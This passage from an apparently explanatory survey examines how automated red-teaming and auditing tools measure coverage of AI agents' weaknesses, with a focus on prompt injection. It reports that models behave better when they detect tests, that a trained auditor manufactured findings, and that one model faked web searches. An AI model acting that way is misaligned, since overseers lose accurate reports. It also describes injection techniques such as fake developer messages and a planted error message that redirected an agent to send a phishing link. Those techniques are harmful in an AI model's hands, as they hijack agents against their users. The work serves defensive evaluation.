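From the second test on, ATA averages the suggestions from all the tests so far. Each has a weight of e^(−|s − 5.5|/3), which gives extreme scores less influence because Komoravolu and Mrini consider them less reliable. If the agent scores 4 on the second test, that test suggests 6.09, with a weight of 0.61. The first test's suggestion of 7.16 has a weight of 0.43. The third test therefore has a difficulty of

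(0.43 × 7.16 + 0.61 × 6.09) / (0.43 + 0.61) ≈ 6.5.

Like the attack loop, ATA uses a judge's score to decide what to try next. An attacker can stop at the first success, but ATA looks for the difficulty level at which the agent starts to fail.

### Whether ATA covers more than people do

Komoravolu and Mrini compared ATA with ten professional annotators on two agents, the travel planner and one that writes Wikipedia-style articles. For each agent, every annotator invented three users, held a conversation as each of them, rated the agent and wrote notes. ATA used the same rating criteria. Komoravolu and Mrini then grouped the annotators' complaints into categories and compared them with the weaknesses ATA had tested.

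| Number of categories | Travel planner | Wikipedia writer |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators complained about | 5 | 7 |
| ATA tested | 8 | 10 |
| On both lists | 3 | 6 |
| Only on ATA's list | 5 | 4 |
| Only on ATA's list, with a score below 6 | 1 | 2 |

Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that ATA finds more diverse and severe failures than the annotators do. The figures support a narrower claim, because the annotators listed only problems they noticed, while ATA's list covers the problems it tested for, including those it didn't find. For example, the list includes the travel planner's strengths, such as its scores of 8.9 out of 10 on contradictory requests and 8.7 on both nonsensical input and changes of topic. An annotator who tried a contradictory request and got a sensible answer would have had no problem to report.

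If we count only scores below 6, an arbitrary cutoff, ATA found three weaknesses that no annotator raised. The travel planner scored 5.8 on unsafe or illegal requests. The Wikipedia writer scored 5.6 on overconfidence and 3.5 on contradictory demands, and the last weakness looks serious.

ATA also missed problems that the human annotators noticed. Five of the ten annotators complained about the travel planner's tone and three about the Wikipedia writer's, but ATA didn't test tone for either agent. Komoravolu and Mrini explain that such expectations are hard to define as weaknesses in advance. ATA did test the Wikipedia writer's structure and formatting, but scored them 7.6, although six annotators had complained about them.

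One model, o3, both wrote and graded the tests. Komoravolu and Mrini defend this by arguing that a judge needs to know what each test is for, just as people know the purpose of the tests they write. That is a good reason to tell the judge the purpose, but they could also tell a different model. If o3 tends to overlook tone, it won't write tests for tone or mark an agent down for it.

The ratings don't show how strictly o3 graded. On a five-point scale, the annotators gave the travel planner 4.07 for handling constraints and 3.63 for communication, while ATA gave it 3.53 and 4.11. Each side rated only its own conversations, so ATA's lower rating for constraints could come from harder tests or harsher grading. The annotators could have distinguished these explanations by grading a sample of ATA's transcripts.

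Another experiment shows that the results depend heavily on which tests ATA writes, and that one run doesn't find all of an agent's weaknesses. Komoravolu and Mrini removed the code analysis and web search and ran ATA again on the same two agents. The Wikipedia writer's score for citations fell from 6.0 to 1.7, while its score for keeping track of context rose from 4.3 to 8.5. The reduced version tested fewer categories overall, but it found that the travel planner invented prices and availability. It gave a score of 5.0 for this, lower than any score the full version had given that agent.

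ATA's clearest advantage is speed. It finished in 20 to 30 minutes on a laptop, whereas the annotators' round took ten days. Those ten days include scheduling, and each annotator held only six conversations, so the figures mostly compare waiting time, which matters to a developer who wants to test a change the same afternoon. They don't show how the costs compare.

### Auditing agents: Petri and Bloom

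Anthropic's open-source tool Petri starts from shorter instructions and tests for misconduct, such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. Each instruction, called a seed, describes a situation for an auditor model to create. The auditor acts out the situation over several turns, playing the user and making up the tools' outputs, while the model under test responds. A third model judges the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

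Seeds make it easy to add situations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 of them, including 70 new ones that cover situations such as agents colluding with one another and professional duties conflicting with ethics. Two auditors each ran every seed on each model, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. The scores don't measure how often a model misbehaves in use, because they depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behavior, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". They are mainly useful for comparing models.

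A more serious problem is that many models can detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. To reduce this, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the model under test and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which the model's output stated that it was being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much they reduce test detection that doesn't appear in the output.

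In the more realistic tests, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which looked like better behavior. When Anthropic's staff read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the temptation because it now came later in the conversation and among mundane material. Those runs don't test whether the model would resist, so they should count as gaps in coverage, not as passes.

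Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that audits a model inside the software people actually use it with. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* lists three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which keep their real instructions and tools during the audit. Petri 3.0 also includes Bloom, which examines one behavior in depth, whereas Petri samples many. The tester describes a behavior, such as sycophancy, and Bloom writes varied scenarios for it, runs them and scores the results. Because a different description produces different scenarios, Meridian Labs advises in *Petri Bloom* that results be cited with the full configuration that produced them. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the tool's results as neutral.

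Training may produce better auditors, but it can also teach them to cheat. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditor for transcripts that a judge found concerning, and separately for identifying behaviors they had hidden in the model under test. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Rewarding the better of two investigations of the same model worked more reliably, but false alarms stayed low only when the training also included models with nothing to find. Claude Haiku 4.5, trained with such models in half the cases, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

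## How coverage is measured

To say that one kind of testing covers more than another, a tester needs to know how much there is to cover. ATA's list of weaknesses was longer than the annotators' list of complaints, but neither list shows how many kinds of weakness the travel planner has. Coverage is a fraction:

coverage = units with at least one qualifying test / all units.

Most disagreements about coverage come from the denominator. The table shows what five common choices would mean for the email assistant.

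| Denominator | Example of one unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A list of harms | Leaking a sign-in code | The different ways of causing each harm |
| A taxonomy of attack techniques | Text that imitates a message from the developer | The harm, the route by which the text arrives, and failures without an attacker |
| A grid of risks by strategies | Leaking a code because of a false deadline | Anything missing from either list, and how common each combination is |
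| Real use | One recent request from a user | Rare events, new features and attacks nobody has tried yet |
| Failures not yet seen | A kind of failure that no run has shown | What these failures are and how much damage they do |

### Tests run and attacks that succeeded

The numerator also needs a definition. Suppose the assistant's owner lists ten harms and tries attacks aimed at eight of them, and the attacks succeed for three. Coverage is 80% if a harm counts as covered once an attack has been tried, but 30% if the attack must succeed.

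The first figure measures the tester's effort and is easy to inflate, since sending one weak email per harm would raise it to 100%. The second depends on both the attacker and the agent. If the developer fixes two of the three weaknesses, the second figure falls to 10%, even if the tester searches as widely as before. A low success figure can therefore mean a narrow search or a robust agent. A reader needs both figures and the attempt budget for each harm to tell which.

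*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage against a list of six harms, including data theft, tool misuse and reward hacking. A harm counts as covered once a single prompt scores above a threshold for it. The paper's automated attacker found 47 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and covered all six harms. That is a low bar, because one success per harm would have been enough. The categories are also so broad that leaking a sign-in code and leaking the user's calendar would both count as data theft, and a successful attack on either would cover both.

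### PIAtlas, a taxonomy of techniques

A list of harms doesn't cover how the attacker words the email, and there are too many possible wordings to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ texts of 50 tokens. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, argue that successful prompt injections still follow fairly few patterns, which they organize in a taxonomy called PIAtlas. They describe a model as making six decisions before it acts on an instruction, each based on a different feature of the text. Attacks in each of the six PIAtlas classes change one of these features but leave the attacker's request the same.

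| Feature the attacker changes | Example in an email that asks for the sign-in code |
|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Tells the assistant to drop the user's request and do this first |
| The apparent source | Copies the format of a message from the developer |
| Legibility to inspection | Encodes the request so that a filter can't read it |
| The reason to comply | Claims that the account will close within the hour |
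| The situation | Asks the assistant to play a bank's security officer |
| The form of the response | Dictates the opening words of the reply, to head off a refusal |

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques in the version that Damianakis and Psounis used for AUTOPI, their automated attacker. Coverage depends heavily on which level a tester counts. An attacker with one working sub-technique in each class would cover 100% of the classes, 18% of the techniques and less than 5% of the sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis report coverage at all three levels.

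Coverage is also harder to measure when attacks combine techniques. The median attack in curated datasets uses three techniques from two classes. If such an attack works, a tester who credits all three techniques may be crediting two that did nothing. AUTOPI avoids this by using one sub-technique per attack, but leaves combinations untested.

Gaps in technique coverage matter because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Suppose the assistant resists 95% of attacks in five of the classes and 60% in the sixth. A test that omits the sixth class will measure 95% resistance, but most attackers who discover the weak class will keep using it. Damianakis and Psounis found such omissions when they collected 444,498 distinct attack texts from 20 public datasets and labeled several thousand of them. Commonly used agent benchmarks include only two to four of the six classes. In one competition,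 people attacking a live defense used fake sources, obfuscation and social engineering far more than the curated datasets do.

By design, PIAtlas does not classify attacks by what the attacker wants, how the text reaches the agent or how the attacker found that text. A tester could therefore cover every sub-technique with one harm and one email address. Full coverage of PIAtlas also does not guarantee full coverage of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis treat the completeness of their six classes as a hypothesis that would be refuted by an attack that works in some other way.

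### An audit of benchmarks on a grid

A grid crosses two lists, so that each cell pairs a target with a way of reaching it. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used one to audit public benchmarks. They started with 932 papers on attacks against language models, published between 2023 and mid-2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks on models already in use, rather than on training. Merging different names for the same attack reduced these to 2,521. Without that step, the denominator would have been much too large, since GCG alone appears under 29 names.

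The team sorted the attacks into a taxonomy with 507 end points, or leaves. The papers supplied attacks for 401 of them. The team added the other 106 from the wider security literature and its own reasoning about what attackers could do, such as planting instructions in a calendar invitation.

The grid has four rows for the attacker's target and six columns for the technique. Each column corresponds to a defense that the attack gets past. For example, a model that perfectly separated outside data from its user's instructions would stop everything in the indirect-injection column. Iyer and colleagues placed three benchmarks on the grid. HarmBench (H) tests whether models produce harmful content, and InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) test prompt injection against agents. In the table, the numbers are leaves, and the letters show which benchmarks cover a cell.

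| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio, video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells (25%), or 17% without the two partly covered cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same pair, and HarmBench overlaps with neither, although Iyer and colleagues report no overlap among the three. Three more benchmarks, all on harmful output, added no cells.

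None of the six benchmarks tests for disrupted service, although one published attack made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. An existing benchmark that added this attack would also have to measure tokens, delay or cost, because a grader that checks only the answer would pass the run.

Iyer and colleagues checked their data in several ways. A human review of 200 classifications by Gemini found 92.0% correct (95% confidence interval 87.4% to 95.0%). Two experts who classified 115 attacks independently chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 classified the same 200 attacks as Gemini, the two models agreed on the row for 94.5% and on the cell for 80.5%. An expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks. Gemini had extracted 76 of these and made no false extractions.

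These checks support the leaf counts more than they support the 25% figure, which comes from a separate step in which the team read the benchmarks' documentation and assigned each benchmark to cells by hand. The results of the two steps don't fully match. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test the theft of information by indirect injection, yet that cell has no leaves. Iyer and colleagues attribute this to a gap in their collection of papers.

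The percentage also depends on how the grid is drawn, and Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that its dimensions are design choices. The benchmarks cover three of four rows (75%) if we merge the six columns into one, or five of six columns (83%) if we merge the rows instead. Measured by leaves, coverage is about 80%, but Iyer and colleagues reject this measure because it reflects what researchers have studied, which may differ from what is dangerous. It also overstates coverage by counting all 364 leaves in HarmBench's cells as covered, although HarmBench has only 18 attack methods.

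The empty bottom row is a more reliable finding than any of these percentages, because it would stay empty however the techniques were grouped. But the audit covers only six of the many public benchmarks, and others may test disrupted service.

Much of the grid is irrelevant to the owner of the email assistant. A stranger who can only send email can't tamper with the model's internals, and most of what they can do belongs in the indirect-injection column, where the benchmarks cover two of four cells. PIAtlas separates the technique from the route by which the text arrives, so it would spread the same emails over six classes. Percentages from the two schemes are therefore not comparable.

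### Using a grid to steer the search

A tester can also use a grid to decide what to try next. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for persistent assistants such as OpenClaw, which store instructions, memories and skills in files and reload them in later sessions. It pairs each of nine risks, such as stolen credentials, with each of 12 strategies, such as poisoned memory, for a total of 108 pairs. It also distinguishes five kinds of file and two stages of an attack: planting an instruction in a file and triggering harm from one already there.

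Without guidance, the language model that writes the attacks keeps reusing the same few combinations. The system therefore counts the samples it has collected for each combination of risk, strategy, stage and file. It periodically gives the model these counts and a summary of overused settings and phrasings, and instructs it to favor combinations with few samples. The system also generates the files and web applications each attack needs, so new situations don't require hand-built environments.

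The full grid has 9 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 1,080 combinations. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 330 cases from the results. It covers 100% of the risks, strategies and kinds of file, but at most 31% of the combinations. Covering every combination may not be the right target, since some may make no practical sense. ASPIRE, another automated attacker, uses combinations of consequence, method and environment. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it counts a combination as covered only after an attack succeeds.

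### Replaying real use

A grid weights every cell equally, whether the situation arises daily or never. A developer with an existing product can instead weight situations by how often they arise in real use. OpenAI described an early version of this approach in 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

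The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and an LLM judge checks it for known kinds of misbehavior. The developer also runs a separate automated audit to find new kinds. The sampled conversations supply the situations, so nobody has to list them in advance. Coverage depends on how many conversations the developer replays and how well the graders recognize a failure.

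For kinds of misbehavior whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in seven. Replay was less accurate at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it beat the assumption that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, which they expect they can reduce.

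Replay also helps with a problem that affected Petri, that models recognize when they are being tested. A detector classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An email agent's inbox, for example, will have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on a live inbox could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. A second model classified runs as real or simulated and was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to chance. The sample included only runs for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and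 many agents' owners don't keep such records.

Outsiders don't have the developer's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. For recent models, the predicted rates of misbehavior were on average within a factor of about three of the actual rates. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest, which suggests that old chats are a poor substitute for the requests agents receive.

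Even good logs leave out rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure must have a true rate of about three in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replays. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. The logs also contain only attacks that people have already sent. Replay is therefore much better for measuring the email assistant's ordinary mistakes than its resistance to a new attack.

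### Estimating what the tests have not found

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will surface only when a model meets the full range of real use. Nobody can list these failures in advance, but testers can estimate how likely the next run is to reveal one. Ecologists who have sampled part of a forest similarly estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to find bugs.

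The basic tool is the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next run shows a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / number of runs.

Suppose the owner of the email assistant runs it on 200 randomly chosen requests and it fails on 30. One kind of failure appears 14 times, another eight times and a third four times, while four more kinds appear once each. The estimated chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure is 4/200, or 2%.

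This works because we can treat one of the 200 runs, chosen at random, as the next one. It will look new only if its kind doesn't appear among the other 199, which is true of exactly four runs.

The estimate is rough for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general guarantee for N independent samples. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true chance by no more than

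1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 200 runs and 95% confidence, this margin is 36 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes about 257,000 runs. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, so the typical error is smaller, but the 2% is still a rough estimate. The owner also can't work out from it how many kinds remain unseen. There could be one that occurs in 2% of runs, or 200 that each occur in 0.01%.

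The estimate depends even more on how the owner groups the failures. It rises to 15% if the owner counts all 30 as different and falls to zero if they all go in one group. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises the same objection to a related method for fuzzing, because it often isn't obvious when two crashes come from the same vulnerability.

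If no run has failed, the formula gives zero, which is far too reassuring. Testers of ordinary software therefore count new behaviors, such as reaching parts of the program that no earlier test reached. They use the chance of a new behavior as an upper limit on the chance of a new bug. For the assistant, a behavior could be a sequence of tool calls. If 12 sequences each appear exactly once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run produces a new one is about 1.2%. This limit is less reliable for agents, because the assistant can use the same sequence of tool calls to send a harmless reply or to leak a code.

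One run can also show several new things. Counting each separately can give absurd results. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a case where the estimated probability after one run is 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, so no run counts twice. In their tests on real software, this cut the median error to a fifth. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that appear in a sample too few times for a reliable judgment.

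### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

These estimates assume that the runs are independent draws from the same distribution. An adaptive attacker violates this assumption by using the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. Suppose 60 of an attacker's 200 emails succeed, all with the same trick. No kind of failure appears exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next run shows a new kind is zero. But the attacker stopped looking for other tricks after finding one that worked, so the zero isn't evidence about what a different search would find.

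Feedback can also make a particular failure more likely as the search goes on, because near misses guide later attempts. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that use feedback in this way. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to test for orders of magnitude longer. But in Böhme's earlier experiments, which ran a fuzzer of this kind on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, the estimates' errors shrank as the tests accumulated. The later work deserves more weight because it analyzes the effect of feedback directly.

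Böhme and colleagues also developed estimates that correct for feedback in fuzzers. Those corrections may not work for a language model that reads a whole transcript and rewrites its email from scratch, because its next attempt is much harder to model than a small change to an input file. A safer approach is to divide the runs. The tester can draw some at random from a fixed pool of requests and attack texts, without regard to earlier results, and calculate the estimate for that pool from these runs alone. The remaining runs can go to an adaptive search for failures outside the pool.

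## Why targeted attacks cover fewer scenarios

Suppose the owner of the email assistant has a budget of 6,000 runs. With ordinary requests, those runs can cover 6,000 scenarios once each, or 1,200 scenarios five times each. A targeted attack repeats the same scenario until it succeeds or is stopped, so the same 6,000 runs may cover fewer than 50. Repetition is the most obvious cause of narrow coverage. Coverage is also narrow because attackers reuse what has worked, someone has to supply a goal and a checker for every attack, and researchers have concentrated on a few kinds of attacker.

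### Attempts on scenarios that never break

Let R be the total number of runs and B the attempt budget for each scenario. A share s of the scenarios survives, and each of these uses all B attempts. In the other scenarios, the attacker stops at its first success, after m attempts on average. An average scenario therefore takes sB + (1 − s)m runs, and the number of scenarios the tester can cover is

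N = R / (sB + (1 − s)m).

The table shows the result for R = 6,000, B = 150 and m = 20.

| Share of scenarios that survive (s) | Runs per scenario | Scenarios covered (N) | Share of runs spent on survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 182 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 71 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 137 | 44 | 99% |

An attacker covers fewer scenarios when the agent is harder to break, because it uses more of its runs on scenarios where it never makes the agent fail. If a developer strengthens an agent and repeats the test with the same number of runs, the test will therefore cover fewer scenarios, and the remaining weaknesses will also be harder to find.

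The run counts that Damianakis and Psounis published for their attacker, AUTOPI, fit this pattern. In one experiment, AUTOPI rewrote a standard attack up to 600 times per scenario. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it failed in 32% of scenarios and averaged 242 runs per scenario. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, it failed in 94% and averaged 565 runs, nearly all of them in the scenarios where it failed. The runs that covered 97 scenarios on Haiku 5.5 would have covered about 227 on Qwen3.6-35B.

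Damianakis and Psounis attacked Qwen3.6-35B on nearly all of the 949 scenarios in the current version of AgentDojo, but cut the number for Haiku 5.5 by keeping only one attacker goal per user task. They didn't attack stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, because running four attackers with hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

Human attackers also make many attempts on each scenario. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* describes the targets in the public prompt-injection competition, which included email assistants, shopping bots and smart home controllers. The competition had only 41 scenarios, and participants made an average of about 510 attempts on each combination of a scenario and a model.

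With fewer attempts per scenario, the same number of runs would cover more scenarios but miss more weaknesses. Climbing the Hill (CtH), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke 42.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B with one attempt, 84.1% with 41 and 87.4% with 100. CtH prepares all its attempts in advance and doesn't stop early, so a tester who allowed one attempt instead of 41 could cover 41 times as many scenarios. But about half of the scenarios that 41 attempts can break would look safe.

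The formula assumes that the attacker stops at the first success. A tester who wants to know every way a scenario can fail has to use the whole budget for each scenario. In the example, that covers 6,000/150 = 40 scenarios, however weak the agent is.

### Returning to what has worked

An attacker can either refine an attack that has shown promise (exploitation) or try something unlike its earlier attempts (exploration). A search rewarded only for successful attacks tends to neglect exploration.

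*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for new harms from the refinement of earlier tests. Its attacker, also called ASPIRE, first reads the agent's list of tools to identify where outside text can enter, such as a mailbox or calendar, and which tools could do harm. It then draws a graph of possible routes from an entry point, through the agent's planning, to a harmful action. The search lasts eight rounds. In each round, an "explore" model proposes up to eight tests of harms the attacker hasn't yet caused, and an "exploit" model proposes up to eight that repair near misses or extend earlier successes. The results update the graph, which records which routes worked, which the agent blocked and which are still untested.

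The exploit model alone succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 vulnerabilities, each a different combination of harm, method and entry point. The explore model alone succeeded less often, in 40.0% of its tests, but found 81 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many. Together, the two models succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96 vulnerabilities.

Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. The exploit model could use only the candidates from the initial reading of the tools, so it had fewer vulnerabilities to find. If each model kept its quota of eight tests per round, the pair also ran twice as many tests as either model alone, which could explain some of the rise from 81 to 96.

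Success rate and variety also did not rise together when He and colleagues changed the language model behind ASPIRE. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, GitHub and daily-life environments, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded more often than Gemini 3.7 Flash (42.3% versus 37.8%). But its successes overall were concentrated in fewer kinds of harm. On a scale where 1 means an even spread, it scored 0.59 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.90.

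The choice of measure can change which defense looks best. PIGuard lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed 18 of the 96 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 for PIGuard. That difference could be due to chance. Still, a developer who looked only at success rates would have concluded that MELON did almost nothing.

Other attackers also rely heavily on a few strategies. Damianakis and Psounis found that over 99% of CtH's successful attacks included a claim of authority and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to comply. PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before it attacks, used its most common technique in 93% of its successful attacks. OpenAI's GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender, which helps explain why OpenAI used a varied group of defenders.

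Weaker evidence comes from Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, who had four language models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. Erdem recorded the order in which each run moved through stages such as scanning the server and breaking into its website. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced 48 different sequences, a Qwen coding model 69 and GPT-4o-mini 98. (Claude Sonnet 4 produced 28, but it ran at a different sampling temperature, and server overloads cut short 39 of its runs.)

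The runs were independent, so no model could reuse what had worked in an earlier run. The study therefore measures how repetitive the models are without feedback, which varies greatly between them. Gemini was the least varied of the three comparable models and the most successful, breaking into all three of the server's services in 85 runs. But the Qwen model was less varied than GPT-4o-mini and also less successful, so the figures don't show a general trade-off between variety and success. GPT-4o-mini's 98 sequences all led toward the same three weaknesses, because the server had no others, so counting different paths can overstate the variety of results.

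A developer who trains a model on a narrow set of attacks can also overestimate its resistance to others. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to resist generated attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### A goal, an entry point and a checker

An ordinary test can reveal failures that nobody predicted. If the owner of the email assistant asks for a summary and reads the trajectory, they can see a deleted message, an invented appointment or a rude reply. A targeted attack usually has a check for only one specified harm. If the attacker wants the sign-in code and the assistant leaks the calendar instead, the program records a failed attack. Covering calendar leaks requires a separate goal and check.

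Someone also has to choose where the planted text goes and write a user request that makes the agent read it. AUTOPI leaves all of this to the benchmark. It connects to AgentDojo and to the released scenarios of the prompt-injection competition through small adapters, which list the scenarios, insert the attack text, run the agent and report whether the check passed. This makes it easy to add a benchmark, but AUTOPI can't attack a situation that no benchmark includes. AutoDojo, another automated attacker, works only with benchmarks based on AgentDojo and skips AgentDojo's simulated office, which has 560 of the 949 scenarios.

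ASPIRE automates much of this work. It derives possible harms from the tools that can change something or reveal private data. Another model then writes the user's request and the planted text. ASPIRE counts an attack as successful only if rules confirm that the harmful action took place and the trajectory links that action to the planted text. The Agent-Testing Agent also writes its own scenarios, but they don't include an attacker.

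In the seven environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, ASPIRE's attacks succeeded through all 27 places where outside text could enter and 60 of the 61 tools that read such text, but they triggered only 52 of the 90 tools that can change something. They triggered 25 of 27 such tools in AgentDojo but 27 of 63 in AgentDyn, where many actions are possible only after several earlier steps. For example, an attack might get the agent to read a poisoned product page but still be several steps away from making it place an order. Generated scenarios therefore widen coverage of entry points more easily than coverage of harms.

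When an attacker can write its own scenarios, its success rate can also reflect how easy those scenarios are. He et al. report that three other attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of their tests against Gemini 3.7 Flash, and they attribute ASPIRE's much higher rate to its broader search. But at least two of those attackers had to use the benchmark's fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE could choose a request that invites the agent to act on what it reads, such as reviewing the calendar and handling any follow-ups. Such a request is realistic, so the resulting failures are worth finding, but the comparison doesn't show how much of ASPIRE's advantage comes from better attacks and how much from easier scenarios.

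### The same few threat models

Even with unlimited runs, testers would cover only the kinds of attack they thought to include. The lack of tests for disrupted service in the benchmark audit is one example.

Many researchers use the same tests. CtH, PIMiner and AutoDojo report results on AgentDojo, as do most published defenses against prompt injection. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use the competition's scenarios in their reports, and Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of its attacks. In most of this work, the attacker plants text in something the agent retrieves with a tool.

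A developer who trains against only one attack route can leave another open. Damianakis and Psounis describe an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user pasted into the conversation. Tests that covered only tool results would have shown an improvement and missed this problem.

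Shared benchmarks make it easier to compare attackers, though. Damianakis and Psounis could compare four attackers on the same scenarios because all four supported AgentDojo. If every team wrote its own threat model, the field would cover more scenarios, but nobody could tell whether one attacker was better than another or just had easier targets.

### AUTOPI's sweep of the taxonomy

Damianakis and Psounis designed AUTOPI to find many different techniques that work. In each scenario, it first tries a standard attack. Then, for each of the 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas, a language model writes a short line of text based on the sub-technique's definition and one example. The model also receives the document where the line will appear, so it can match the style.

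If the whole sweep fails, AUTOPI returns to the failed lines and tries three variants of each. A judge reads the failed run and gives a reason for the failure, such as that the agent ignored the text or found it out of place. The next variant must address that reason but keep the same sub-technique, so that the search doesn't narrow to a few sub-techniques. The search stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

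In one AgentDojo scenario, the user asks the agent to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice, while the attacker wants the agent to send her a phishing link. AUTOPI succeeded on its seventh attempt by planting a fake error message, which said that the summary was blocked and instructed the agent to send the link instead.

The table shows results for Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. To compare success rates fairly, Damianakis and Psounis gave each attacker about the same amount of computing, including any training, so attackers that used more computing per attempt got fewer attempts. The technique counts come from a separate test in which the three competing attackers had more than an equal share of computing.

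| Attacker | Techniques with a success (of 34) | Attempts per scenario at equal computing | Scenarios broken at equal computing | GPU-seconds per attempt, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, full sweep | 31 | 529 | 42.9% | 0.6 |
| AUTOPI, rewriting the standard attack | 20 | 601 | 68.2% | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 32 | 57.3% | 14.5 |
| CtH | 21 | 41 | 84.1% | at least 4.7 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | – | – | 2.9 |

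(AutoDojo has no overall success rate because it skips the simulated office. On the other three environments, it broke 62.2% of the scenarios, compared with 73.6% for the full sweep, although it used about three times its share of computing.)

The full sweep covered 91% of the techniques and no competitor covered more than 65%, even though CtH broke about twice as many scenarios. Some of the sweep's successes used techniques that didn't work for any competitor, such as writing the instruction in French or asking for a script in which the assistant carries it out.

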